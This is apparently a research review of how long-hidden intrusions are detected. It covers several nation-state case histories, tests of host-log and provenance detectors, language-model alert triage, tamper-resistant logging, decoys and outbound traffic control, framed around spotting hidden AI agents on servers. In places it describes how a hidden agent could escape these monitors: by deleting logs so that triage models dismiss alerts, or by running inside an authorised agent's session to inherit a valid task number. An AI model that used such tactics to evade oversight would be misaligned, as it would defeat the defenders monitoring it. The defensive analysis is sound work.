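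Other evidence raised no alert or was never collected. A faulty tool used by the testers sent out 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not classify it as abnormal. Nobody at the agency monitored outgoing requests to look up internet addresses, because the defenders thought their parent organisation was doing it. After the defenders identified one of the testers' programs, they wrote rules that found several similar programs but none of the testers' other six command-and-control systems.

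The exercise also shows how a wrong start date can get into breach statistics. The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so records of the first entry could have expired before the testers revealed themselves. The testers had also changed the dates on some files, and analysts who trusted those dates misjudged when the breach had begun.

Some of the test conditions favored the defenders. The testers left the system logs intact, which a real intruder might not have done, and after meeting their first objectives they imitated less skilled intruders to attract attention.

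One such test gives only a rough upper limit on the daily chance of discovery. Counting all five months as 150 days inside the network, which slightly overstates the stay, an intruder facing a 5% daily chance of discovery would last that long about once in 2,200 attempts. At 2% a day, the probability of lasting that long is about 5%, and at 0.1% it is 86%. The agency's daily chance of finding this team was therefore probably below 2%, but one test isn't enough to tell whether it was 1% or 0.01%. Narrowing the range would take many exercises, counting both failures and successes.

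An exercise by a skilled red team at one agency also can't represent all intruders or all organisations. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another exercise, at a US critical infrastructure organisation that had asked for it, and organisations that volunteer may differ from those that don't. But an exercise gives defenders a complete list of the intruder's actions to compare with their own records one by one, which breach statistics can't. At the federal agency, staff established the full extent of the intrusion through this comparison only when they combined the logs from individual machines, the internal network, outbound traffic and sign-ins.

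## Case histories: long-hidden human intrusions and what exposed them

Investigators of real intrusions have to reconstruct what the intruders did from whatever records survive. Four campaigns have unusually detailed public accounts: SolarWinds, which US officials and security companies link to Russian intelligence, and Storm-0558, Volt Typhoon and BRICKSTORM, which they link to China. In all four, the intruders used stolen or forged credentials, so much of what they did looked like the work of employees or administrators.

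### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that administrators use to manage networks. Intruders got into the company's build process, which turns source code into a finished product, and added a hidden program to Orion's updates. Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security company FireEye, said at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that the intruders had rehearsed in October 2019 by adding harmless code. The altered updates went out between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded them. The intruders then exploited this access at about 100 organisations.

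The campaign stayed secret until December 2020, 14 months after the rehearsal. The intruders stayed in individual networks for four to nine months, according to WIRED. The altered software reached Mandiant, then part of FireEye, on 28 July 2020, according to *The DOJ discovered the SolarWinds breach months before it was made public* (2023), a repost of WIRED's reporting. FireEye noticed the intruders about four months later. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* quotes Mandia describing how they were active for three hours one day, then not for a week, then for another couple of hours.

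FireEye had sign-in records for this period, but the intruders had stolen the keys and credentials that its systems used to check identity. Mandia told the senators that the only sign of such an attack might be "somebody logging in as one of your employees." Records from other victims would not have helped much, because the intruders controlled each victim's machines from different internet addresses. Microsoft could see the attack on its customers only after it reached their cloud services.

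An alert in late November 2020 exposed the campaign. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) reports that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive sign-in codes. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone goes on sale, but FireEye's staff checked and found that the employee had not registered one. More than 100 employees then worked on the investigation. The earliest trace they found was on an Orion server, so they took apart an update containing 18,000 files and discovered the hidden program. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

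In late May 2020, six months before the intrusion was exposed, the US Justice Department noticed that a server running a trial copy of Orion was contacting an unfamiliar outside system. According to Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, the department "didn't realize what it detected." It brought in Mandiant and pointed SolarWinds to a specific file. The WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* reports that SolarWinds' engineers found no vulnerability in their code, and that the department and the company stopped communicating after some weeks. Another chance may have come in August 2020, when someone at a Commerce Department agency scanned a copy of a backdoor file from the campaign. Krebs on Security (2021) could not establish what, if anything, the agency's staff did about it.

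The Justice Department's clue, unusual traffic, was better than FireEye's in one respect, because it pointed directly to the Orion server, which FireEye examined only after exhausting its other leads. But unusual traffic can have many innocent causes, whereas FireEye could settle its alert by checking with one employee. Reading Orion's source code would not have revealed the problem either, since the intruders had changed the build process instead. Thompson had demonstrated the same weakness in 1984 with his altered compiler.

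### Storm-0558, 2023

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a group that read email in the company's cloud service in May and June 2023, at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens, the digital passes that show a user has signed in. The key let the group forge tokens, and a flaw in Microsoft's checks made them work on government and business accounts.

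The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft put the start at 15 May, a month before the State Department became the first to notice something odd, on 15 June. Standard logs went back only 30 days, so the start date may just be the date of the oldest available records, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier. However, the earliest outside server that investigators could link to the campaign also dates from May, which supports Microsoft's date but doesn't prove it.

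The key record was a log of which applications opened which items in a mailbox. Microsoft supplied it only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Even organisations with the log seldom analysed it in detail, because it is very large. The State Department had used it to list the applications that normally opened its mailboxes and had written rules to flag departures from that pattern.

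On 16 June one of these rules, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. CISA later simulated the email theft and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating entries in this log. Microsoft's service wrote those entries, so falsifying the records on a victim's own computers would not have removed them.

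The group opened six more State Department accounts between 21 and 24 June, after the intrusion had been noticed but while Microsoft was still working out how the group got in. Microsoft first suspected stolen credentials or compromised devices, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices. On 26 June Microsoft realised that the tokens were forged. Once it had revoked the signing key, no legitimate system was using it, so every new attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders. An alert on such attempts has practically no false alarms, however rare intrusions are.

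Victims without the premium licence could not check what had happened to them. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the group had taken data on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft switched on the detailed log for the department, but had never collected the entries for earlier activity.

The same group had already entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft let the laptop connect without detecting that it was compromised. The company suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence. It investigated 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs to determine how or when the theft happened. If the group took the key in 2021, it held the key for about two years, and the six weeks cover only its known use against these mailboxes.

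Microsoft could also have recognised the forged tokens if it had kept a list of the tokens it issued and checked incoming tokens against it, as Google does where possible. This check, like a list of authorised jobs, doesn't require anyone to judge whether behaviour looks suspicious.

### Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023 and 2024

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, entered the networks of US communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), US agencies conclude that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. The agencies found signs that it had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

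If an intruder's daily chance of discovery stayed constant, it would have to be below about 0.04% for the intruder to have an even chance of lasting five years. But CISA gives five years as the longest known stays, not the average, so this calculation describes the networks where the group was hardest to find.

The group rarely installed malware after getting in. It used valid accounts and tools already on the machines, and did little beyond studying the network and collecting fresh credentials. It also deleted some logs, but investigators still found evidence in records kept for other purposes, including a firewall's crash logs, the command history on a server that handled sign-ins, and a file system's entry for a file that no longer existed. An intruder has to know about all such records to leave no trace, but defenders may miss them if they check only the main security log.

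The public account is less clear about what first exposed the group. US agencies and private companies disclosed some of its activity in May 2023, and the agencies then worked out the extent of the campaign while responding to incidents at individual victims. At one victim, a security company observed the group copying credentials at regular intervals. Such outside help doesn't reach everyone. Some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security, and Carmakal told a US House committee that investigators sometimes struggle to contact smaller organisations, such as municipalities without security staff (*Carmakal Written Statement*, 2024).

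The clearest missed chances to detect the group were its repeated thefts of credentials. At one organisation it probably copied the central database of accounts and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. At another it took the database twice in nine months. Backup software may copy the same database, so a single copy is weak evidence of theft, but a copy that matches no scheduled backup is worth investigating. At a water utility, the group used an administrator's credentials to move through four servers over nine months. Each move required a connection that the utility could have compared with the administrator's actual work.

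CISA also describes unusual attempts to sign in to one victim's cloud accounts while Volt Typhoon was in the victim's network. Investigators could not establish whether the group made them.

### BRICKSTORM, reported in 2025

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025 at US law firms, software providers and other companies. The intruders used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and stayed for an average of 393 days. That figure may be an underestimate, because in many cases the records of their entry had expired.

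The intruders installed the program mainly on appliances, which are devices with built-in software, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. These devices cannot run the usual security software and are often missing from equipment lists and central logs, so a security team may not know which ones it is failing to monitor.

Neighbouring systems recorded more. Many of the intrusions reached the platform that manages an organisation's virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. This platform keeps its own log of administrative actions. One published extract shows that somebody copied a server that held account credentials and deleted the copy, in about 28 minutes. Another shows that an administrator account was created and then deleted about 13 minutes later. Either could have been legitimate maintenance, but if so, an administrator would be able to confirm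 it.

Yoder and colleagues report that the most effective way to find BRICKSTORM on appliances was to scan files for patterns characteristic of the program's code. Several customers found it by scanning their backups. In several cases the program was gone from the live machine, and investigators found it only in a backup image, a stored copy of the machine's disk. A backup can therefore be evidence even when no log has survived, if it dates from the right period and the intruder has not altered it.

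But scanning for code patterns works only after someone has obtained a sample. The investigators never saw the intruders use an identical copy of the program or the same control address against two victims, so searching for exact matches from earlier cases was of little use. They also recommended looking for unusual behaviour. For example, an appliance's management address should normally contact the internet only to fetch updates and send crash reports to its manufacturer. Regular connections from that address to an unknown destination were a potential warning sign, which victims could have looked for in their firewall logs if they had kept them.

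A quiet network after an investigation did not prove that the intruders were gone. In one case, the intruders installed another copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim had begun its response, and set it not to contact them until a date months later.

The average of 393 days covers only the intrusions found by September 2025, and more cases were likely to follow. Google's chief threat analyst, quoted in The Stack, expected many organisations that searched to find that the group had been in their networks for some time. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that the company expected traces to keep surfacing for at least two years.

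### Identity alerts and outside tips

The two campaigns with a known first alert were both discovered through activity on user accounts. One alert was for a phone added to an employee's account, and the other was for unusual access to mailboxes. Both alerts also had common innocent explanations, but a low base rate matters less when an alert can be checked quickly and the check gives a clear answer. For example, if one phone registration in 1,000 is an intruder's and asking the account's owner about each takes five minutes, finding the intruder takes about 83 hours of work. An organisation that sees a few registrations a day can manage that.

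This check requires a person to ask, but many credentials belong to programs, and a hidden agent may use one of those. The check then works only if the organisation knows who is responsible for each program and what the program is supposed to do.

Most victims learned of the intrusion from somebody else. Microsoft found out about Storm-0558 from the State Department, and most of the other organisations could learn of it only because Microsoft searched its own records for them. In the SolarWinds case, according to Mandia, victims did not know that intruders had got in until the authorities or a business partner told them. Microsoft's president testified that without FireEye's openness the company "would likely still be unaware of this campaign."

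A campaign against many organisations gives defenders many chances to notice it. If each of 22 victims independently has a 5% chance of detecting the intrusion, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^22, or about 68%. One victim's discovery helps the others only if that victim reports it and somebody can identify the remaining targets. Victims also have to believe the warning. After Storm-0558, some told the FBI that they had dismissed Microsoft's notices as spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email telling him to change his password might be fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. About a month later, the FBI told him that intruders had got into his account.

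### What longer retention can fix

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies give customers logs of access to their business data at no extra charge and keep those logs for at least six months. For signing keys, it recommended keeping logs for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires. If this rule had been in force in July 2023, soon after the Storm-0558 intrusion, it would have required records of the 2016 key going back to its first use, and those records might have shown when the intruders took the key.

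Six months of logs would still cover less than half of an average BRICKSTORM stay and a tenth of a five-year stay. Keeping logs longer also can't recover records that were never made, such as the Commerce Department's missing mail entries, or those that Volt Typhoon deleted. In 2020, the Justice Department did notice the suspicious traffic in time, but neither its investigators nor the companies it consulted understood what it meant.

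### How far four cases generalise

These cases are famous because the intruders stayed hidden, chose important targets and were eventually discovered. They therefore can't show how often intrusions last for months, or what share of intruders an identity alert would catch. Estimating that share would require knowing how many intruders registered a phone without anyone following up, and how many never did anything that would have triggered such an alert. Estimating the false alarm rate would also require counts of harmless events, which the public accounts don't give for the State Department's rule or FireEye's phone alert.

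Hindsight also makes missed signals look clearer than they were. The Justice Department's unusual traffic stands out now because it came from a SolarWinds server, but security teams investigate unusual traffic all the time, and most of it doesn't lead to the discovery of a major intrusion. All four groups had government backing, and many of their known victims were American, so the cases are weak evidence about criminals who want quick payment or about networks in other countries.

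Some of the accounts also come from companies with an interest in how readers judge them. FireEye and Google sell security services, and Microsoft was explaining its own failure. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft of its signing key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct the public statement until March 2024.

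Storm-0558 comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same intruders used the same method on many organisations within a few weeks. The State Department had the detailed mail log and detected them, while the Commerce Department and the British victims lacked the log and didn't detect them. But the State Department also had staff with three years' experience investigating unusual mailbox access, so even here we can't separate the value of the log from their skill.

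## Tests of host logging and anomaly detection

Servers can log what their programs do, much like the mailbox log that led to the discovery of Storm-0558. Researchers have tried for decades to build software that detects intruders from these logs. Several detectors published since 2020 scored almost perfectly in tests, but when other researchers repeated the tests in 2025 and 2026, the results were much worse, especially on machines with real users.

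### What a host can record

An operating system can log each process as it starts, with the account, the command and the parent process that started it. More detailed logging covers system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another process or make a connection. Servers can also log sign-ins, file changes and scheduled tasks, which start programs at set times. Outside the machine, cloud companies also log calls to the control plane, the interface customers use to create machines, storage and keys.

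Suppose an unauthorised background process arrives on a company's web server one night. It might leave these records:

| Time | Event | Record | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 02:14 | The web application starts a command shell | Process start, with parent | A maintenance script |
| Day 1, 02:15 | The shell saves a new program and runs it | File change, process start | A software update |
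| Day 1, 02:16 | The program adds a task that restarts it every hour | Scheduled tasks | Routine administration |
| Day 1, 02:20 | The program reads a file containing a cloud credential | System call | A backup |
| Day 3 | Somebody uses the credential to create a second key | Control-plane log | An administrator replacing an old key |
| Day 12 | The program signs in to a database server and copies a table | Sign-in log, system calls | A monthly report |

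No single log contains all six events. The file read may be missing altogether, because files are read so often that many organisations don't log reads.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule describes an event that should raise an alert, such as "a web application starts a command shell". An analyst writes the rule, and software compares every new event with it. This rule would catch the invented process at 02:14, before it had arranged to restart itself. But a rule covers only what its writer thought of, and one broad enough to catch many attacks also matches a lot of ordinary work.

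Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a set of 29 fixed patterns against 26 types of attack on a simulated company network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The patterns matched 73% of the attacks, but also 4,640 harmless events a day. When analysts could accept only 100 false alarms a day, the same patterns found 1% of the attacks.

### Statistical baselines

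A baseline is a description of normal behaviour that software learns from past records. Dorothy Denning set out the general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). One version works like this:

1. Count something over a period without intrusions, such as the number of files a program opens each hour.
2. Calculate the mean, *m*, and the standard deviation, *s*, which measures how widely the counts vary.
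3. Flag any later count outside the range *m* ± *d* × *s*, where *d* is a number the defender chooses.

If *d* is 4, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/*d*², or one in 16, of the counts will fall outside the range, whatever the shape of the data. If the counts follow a bell curve, only about one in 16,000 will. A company making 50,000 such checks a day could therefore get about three false alarms or as many as 3,125, depending on how its computers normally behave.

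A detector that only counts events ignores their order. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Stephanie Forrest and colleagues described a detector that records the short sequences of system calls a program normally makes. In a simplified version with sequences of three, a program that normally calls open, read, read, close has two normal sequences: open-read-read and read-read-close. If it later calls open, read, connect, close, it produces two sequences that are not on record, and the detector raises an alert.

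Han, Pasquier and colleagues (2020) argue in *UNICORN* that short sequences of system calls are a poor way to find patient intruders. These sequences leave out the history behind each call, which leads to many false alarms and lets an intruder imitate normal sequences.

Weak signals are more useful in combination. Canale's system keeps a risk score, *r*, for each person, machine or program. When a signal of weight *w* arrives, the score becomes

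1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Signals of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 give a score of 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.75, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, this method found 11 to 19 percentage points more of the simulated attacks than well-tuned rules did. But the score halves every six hours, so the invented process's activity on its first night would have almost no effect on its score by day 3, and none by day 12.

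### Linking events that are days apart

A provenance graph avoids this problem by linking events by cause instead of time. In the invented case, it traces the process that copies the table on day 12 back through the scheduled task, the new program and the shell to the web application, despite the 11-day gap.

Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Kairos*, describe a detector that works in four steps:

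1. It turns each logged event into a link between two nodes, such as "process A wrote file B".
2. A neural network trained on normal activity predicts what kind of link it will be, from the history and surroundings of both nodes. A bad prediction means the event is unusual.
3. Every 15 minutes, the detector picks out the suspicious nodes. It joins this period to earlier ones that share a suspicious node, however long ago they were, and raises an alert if their combined score is too high.
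4. It reduces the flagged periods to a small graph for an analyst to read.

In one of the test attacks, the intruder got in through a web browser, left a program on the machine for a few days and then used it to take over the mail software. The log had 32.4 million entries, of which about 3,119 belonged to the attack. Kairos reduced the log to a graph with 20 nodes and 29 links but missed a few of the attacker's actions.

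UNICORN summarises the whole history of a machine in a fixed amount of memory and compares the summary with those of normal machines. It gives less and less weight to old events, except those with a causal link to recent ones.

### The DARPA tests

Most tests of these detectors use recordings from DARPA's Transparent Computing programme. The programme's third exercise lasted two weeks in 2018. One team attacked a small network with web, email and file servers while other teams recorded what the machines did. The attacks included phishing emails and backdoors in a browser and a web server. The attackers also generated the normal activity, such as web browsing. Three of the recordings are called CADETS, ClearScope and THEIA, after the systems that made them.

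UNICORN detected every attack in all three datasets. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 98% to 100%. However, it judged whole recordings, each covering millions of events, so an alarm meant only that there was an attack somewhere in the recording. The THEIA data included just two recordings without an attack, so UNICORN's perfect precision there is very weak evidence about false alarms. Han and colleagues also ran two kinds of attack of their own, in which the intruder already knew the target and didn't have to search for weaknesses. UNICORN detected 96% of the first kind with 85% precision, and 80% of the second with 75% precision.

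Kairos classified 15-minute periods and flagged every period that contained an attack. It also flagged about 1% of the harmless periods, roughly one a day in the THEIA data. This is manageable for one small network, but the flagged periods contain many harmless events, and an analyst still has to find the malicious ones.

### Do the scores survive?

Bilot and Pasquier (2025) summarise their group's re-tests in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* and show how the choice of what to count as malicious inflated many scores. Some studies counted everything within two links of an attack, and others counted everything descended from it. These methods labelled thousands of nodes in a recording as malicious, but the researchers found only 41 to 123 when they checked by hand against DARPA's description of the attacks.

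In an extreme example from *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026), the detector ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on the CADETS data and had a precision of 93.8% under its published scoring method. Only seven of those alarms were on nodes that ThreaTrace's own list marks as malicious, a precision of 0.7%. The published method produces the higher figure because it gives credit for malicious nodes near an alarm and ignores false alarms near a malicious node.

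Moon and colleagues also re-scored Kairos, ranking single nodes from most to least suspicious. They then counted how far down the list an analyst would have to read to find at least one node from every attack:

| Recording | Attack periods flagged (Cheng and colleagues) | Harmless periods flagged (Cheng and colleagues) | Nodes to read (Moon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 4 of 4 | 1 of 175 | 8,804 |
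| ClearScope | 5 of 5 | 2 of 114 | 46 |
| THEIA | 9 of 9 | 2 of 218 | 1,600 |

The comparison is a little unfair to Kairos because its designers built it to flag time periods rather than rank nodes. Both sets of figures can be correct, since Kairos was good at detecting when something was wrong but much worse at identifying which program was responsible.

Researchers had also used the test's answers to tune their detectors. Developers save several versions of a neural network during training. Moon and colleagues found that the released code for two leading detectors, Orthrus and Velox, picked whichever version did best on the test, which nobody could do before a real attack. Their main measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds every attack with few false alarms. Without the test's answers to guide the choice of version, Velox's score on THEIA fell from 0.76 to 0.42, and Orthrus's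 fell from 0.57 to 0.27.

Many detectors raise an alarm when a score exceeds the highest score from a period of normal activity. If that period contains *N* scores and later activity is no different, each new harmless score has a 1 in *N* + 1 chance of exceeding the threshold. A detector calibrated on one day and then run for 30 similar days would therefore produce about 30 false alarms on average, no matter how well it was designed.

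Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, asked whether the DARPA data needs complex detectors. They compared four neural networks with a plain list of the program names and locations that appeared during training. Anything not on the list raised an alarm. On all four recordings they used, the list had the best F1 score (a combination of precision and the share of attack processes found) when each detector used a threshold set in advance.

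The list was still not a good detector. On THEIA it found about 60% of the attack processes, and 18% of its alarms were real. On CADETS it found only about 1% of the attack processes. One of the neural networks did much better than the list on THEIA at a lower threshold, but the researchers found that threshold by looking at the test results. The list would catch the invented process at 02:15, when a program with an unknown name first runs, but it would miss an intruder who used only programs already on the machine, as Volt Typhoon mostly did.

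The recordings may also make attacks too easy to detect. *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the normal activity in them is scripted and repetitive, so an attack stands out.

### On real company machines

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on logs from the customers of a large technology company. In one case, intruders had taken over more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. The attack resembles one kind of hidden agent, because the intruders wanted the servers' computing power and arranged for their program to keep running. The detectors learned from four days of logs from one of these servers, then examined the first day of the attack.

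| Detector | Malicious items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NodLink | 86% | 18.5% | 39,830 |
| Magic | 39% | 51% | 116,374 |
| Kairos | 1.6% | 52% | 28,302 |
| Flash | 0.35% | 4.3% | 9,668 |
| Orthrus | 0.03% | Less than 0.01% | 9 |

Orthrus may have been one of the more useful detectors, although it looks like the worst in the second column. It flagged an average of nine malicious items and nine harmless ones, and an analyst could check all 18 in a morning. One real alert is enough to start an investigation. However, its results varied, and in one run that Xiao and colleagues describe in more detail, all six of its alerts were false.

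NodLink's alerts are more manageable when grouped by program or file, because the same program can run thousands of times and each run counts as a separate item. In the detailed run, its 39,817 false alarms came from only 321 distinct programs and files, and its correct alerts came from 112. About a quarter of the distinct programs and files it flagged were therefore malicious.

Detectors also need a period of normal activity to learn from, and UNICORN and Kairos assume that no intruder is present during that period. In another of Xiao and colleagues' cases, a data thief had entered a computer before monitoring began, so the training logs already included the theft. NodLink still flagged 95% of the malicious processes, because they were rare even in the training data, but it also raised about 1,500 false alarms. The other four detectors did little better than chance, or worse.

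On a third machine, where the user's activity changed every day, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of items during a week with no attacks. Many of the false alarms came from rare but legitimate events, such as a Windows process that ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information.

### Language models as alert readers

Detectors produce more alerts than people can read, so some organisations, including Hugging Face, use language models for triage, the first decision on whether to dismiss an alert or pass it to an analyst. The main danger is that nobody may review the alerts the model dismisses.

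In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues gave 1,247 alerts to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and let it search the surrounding logs. They tested five common ways of organising its work. The model dismissed 40% of the alerts that came from real attacks in the best of these and 70% in the worst. Asking it to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

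Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. With one method, the model dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but 30% when at least one search returned records. A hidden agent could therefore make dismissals more likely by deleting logs, even if it has no information about the model.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among four agents. One proposes a decision, another carries out its searches, a third argues against the proposal and a fourth acts as judge. The judge can dismiss an alert only if the search has been thorough or there is positive evidence that the alert is harmless. This cut the share of missed attack alerts to 3.1%, and only about 1% of harmless alerts went to an analyst. But nearly all the attack alerts came from scans of a web server, and just two involved an intruder gaining extra permissions on a machine, so the test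 shows little about a quiet process already running on a machine.

Newer models do better on some tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified all 50 attack alerts and 46 of the 50 harmless ones in one set. But the model was given a relevant recording of network traffic for each alert, so it didn't have to find the evidence itself.

In Canale's simulation, a language model dismissed 90% of the false alarms it read, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. The system was safer when fixed rules first decided which alerts the model could dismiss and sent the riskiest straight to analysts. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, the complete system kept 61% of attacks at about six false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks that the rules left to it. With so few attacks, the true dismissal rate could still be as high as 11%, and the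 model dismissed four attacks in a repeat on newly simulated networks. The system found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had excluded from its tuning. On real logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detectors found the intruders only once within the ten-alarm limit.

### Records that an intruder can't quietly change

All these methods depend on logs that an intruder with full control of a machine could falsify. Defenders can protect the logs in several ways.

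The simplest way to protect logs is to send each record to another machine as soon as the host creates it. If a server sends its logs every five minutes, an intruder that breaks in and gains full control between transfers can delete the evidence of how it got in. UNICORN can send data over the network as it is collected, so the detector doesn't have to run on a machine that may be compromised.

**Append-only storage.** The copies need a store that accepts new records but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones. The server's credential should allow it only to add records. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the server can use that credential to erase the copies.

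**Chaining.** A hash function turns any data into a short code, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same code. In a chained log, each record's code also depends on the one before it:

code(n) = hash(code(n − 1), record n)

If somebody removes record 500, every later code stops matching. An intruder could recalculate all the codes after the change, so the defender has to keep a recent one somewhere else. If the server sends its latest code to another machine every minute, the intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of records undetected. Chaining can't restore a missing record or stop a compromised machine from adding false ones.

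The hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines, can also keep records, as Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed, but the BRICKSTORM intruders often reached the platform that manages the hypervisor.

**Retention.** Logs should last longer than an intruder is likely to stay, which in the BRICKSTORM cases was more than a year on average.

Keeping everything that long is expensive. Han and colleagues' 2 billion records took up about 1.5 terabytes, or 750 bytes each. At that size, a server producing 10 million records a day would fill 2.7 terabytes a year before compression. It is cheaper to keep full system-call records for a few weeks and only process starts, sign-ins, scheduled tasks and control-plane calls for years. In the invented case, this would keep at least a partial record of five of the six events and lose only the record of the credential file being read.

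### Decoy credentials and files

A decoy is a credential, file or machine that no legitimate program has a reason to use. Any use of a decoy is suspicious, as with Microsoft's revoked signing key, so defenders don't need to learn what normal activity looks like.

How likely an intruder is to touch a decoy depends on how many things it tries. Suppose a server holds 20 credentials, two of them decoys, and an intruder who can't tell them apart tries *k* of them at random. The probability that it avoids both decoys is

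(20 − k)(19 − k) / (20 × 19)

An intruder that tries five credentials has a 45% chance of using a decoy, and the chance rises to 76% with ten. An intruder that already has the credential it needs may never try another. The invented process read a single credential file, so it would have used a decoy only if that file had contained one.

Decoys have been tested in at least one large controlled experiment. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had more than 130 professional testers attack networks, some of which contained decoy machines. Some testers were told to expect deception. The testers' behaviour was affected most when decoys were present and they had been warned. The study measured how far the testers got, but not how soon a defender would have noticed them, and its decoys were machines rather than credentials.

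### When the normal workload is AI agents

All these methods become harder to use on servers where authorised AI agents work. An agent may write a new script for each task, run it once and delete it. A rule that flags unknown programs, or names missing from a simple list, would then raise alerts constantly.

Xiao and colleagues' measurements show that more varied work produces much more unfamiliar activity, even without agents. In the DARPA data, more than 96% of processes had less than 20% of their log entries unlike anything in the training period. On a real company machine, only about 65% of processes were that familiar, and about 20% had no familiar activity at all. A server full of coding agents could be even less predictable, although that depends on the work. Cai and colleagues, for example, used an AI agent to generate normal activity for their new dataset, partly because it behaved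 consistently on routine office tasks.

Agents could also set off decoys by accident. For example, an agent may open a decoy file while searching a folder for useful information. Raising an alert only when something uses a decoy credential, not when it reads one, would avoid many of these false alarms. An authorised agent that tries a credential nobody gave it is worth investigating anyway.

Defenders may do better with limits that stay fixed while the agents' actions vary, such as which accounts an agent can use and which data it can open. They can also give every authorised task a number that all its processes inherit. The invented process would then stand out at 02:15 because it would have no task number, however strange the other programs on the server looked. This check fails if the intruder starts its process from inside an authorised agent's session, because the process would inherit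 a valid number.

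## Measurements of outbound traffic monitoring

An intruder who controls a server can falsify its logs, but traffic leaving the server has to pass through switches, routers and firewalls that the intruder may not control. Defenders can use this equipment to record and block outbound traffic. Because programs encrypt most of what they send, the records mainly show where the traffic went, when, and how much there was.

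### What encrypted traffic reveals

Before a program contacts a website, it normally looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. It then connects to that address and agrees with the server on how to encrypt the messages that follow, usually using the TLS standard. To read the contents, a defender can route traffic through a proxy, a server that decrypts each message, inspects it and encrypts it again.

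| Information | Ordinary network records | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Address, time and amount of data | Yes | Yes |
| Name of the remote site | Usually, from the name lookup or the start of the connection | Yes |
| Kind of program | A rough guess, from how it sets up encryption | A better guess |
| Prompts, commands and keys | No | Yes |

*When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) compared monitoring with and without decryption, using simulated agents that called remote tools. Without decryption, the sensors could tell that the traffic came from a program and not a web browser, but it matched nothing in a database of known malicious software. With decryption, they could read database queries, file paths and terminal commands. However, Suricata, a widely used program that compares traffic with fixed rules, raised no useful alerts in either case because none of its 44,236 rules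 described an agent's tool calls.

Ordinary network records are also becoming less informative. The current version of TLS encrypts most of the opening exchange, and a newer extension can hide the site's name.

### Approved destinations and default denial

With default denial, a firewall or proxy blocks every outbound connection unless its destination is on an approved list. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent runtime blocks all outbound network connections by default* (2026) describes a product whose proxy intercepts each connection an agent attempts and rejects any that the written policy doesn't allow. After the Hugging Face intrusion, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* passed on advice that organisations should allow only the outbound connections they need.

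Default denial also helps with detection, because the firewall can record each attempt it blocks. A database server that needs only a backup service and a source of software updates has little innocent reason to contact anything else. A blocked attempt from that server is therefore a much better alert than an unusual connection from a developer's laptop, which may contact hundreds of new sites a week.

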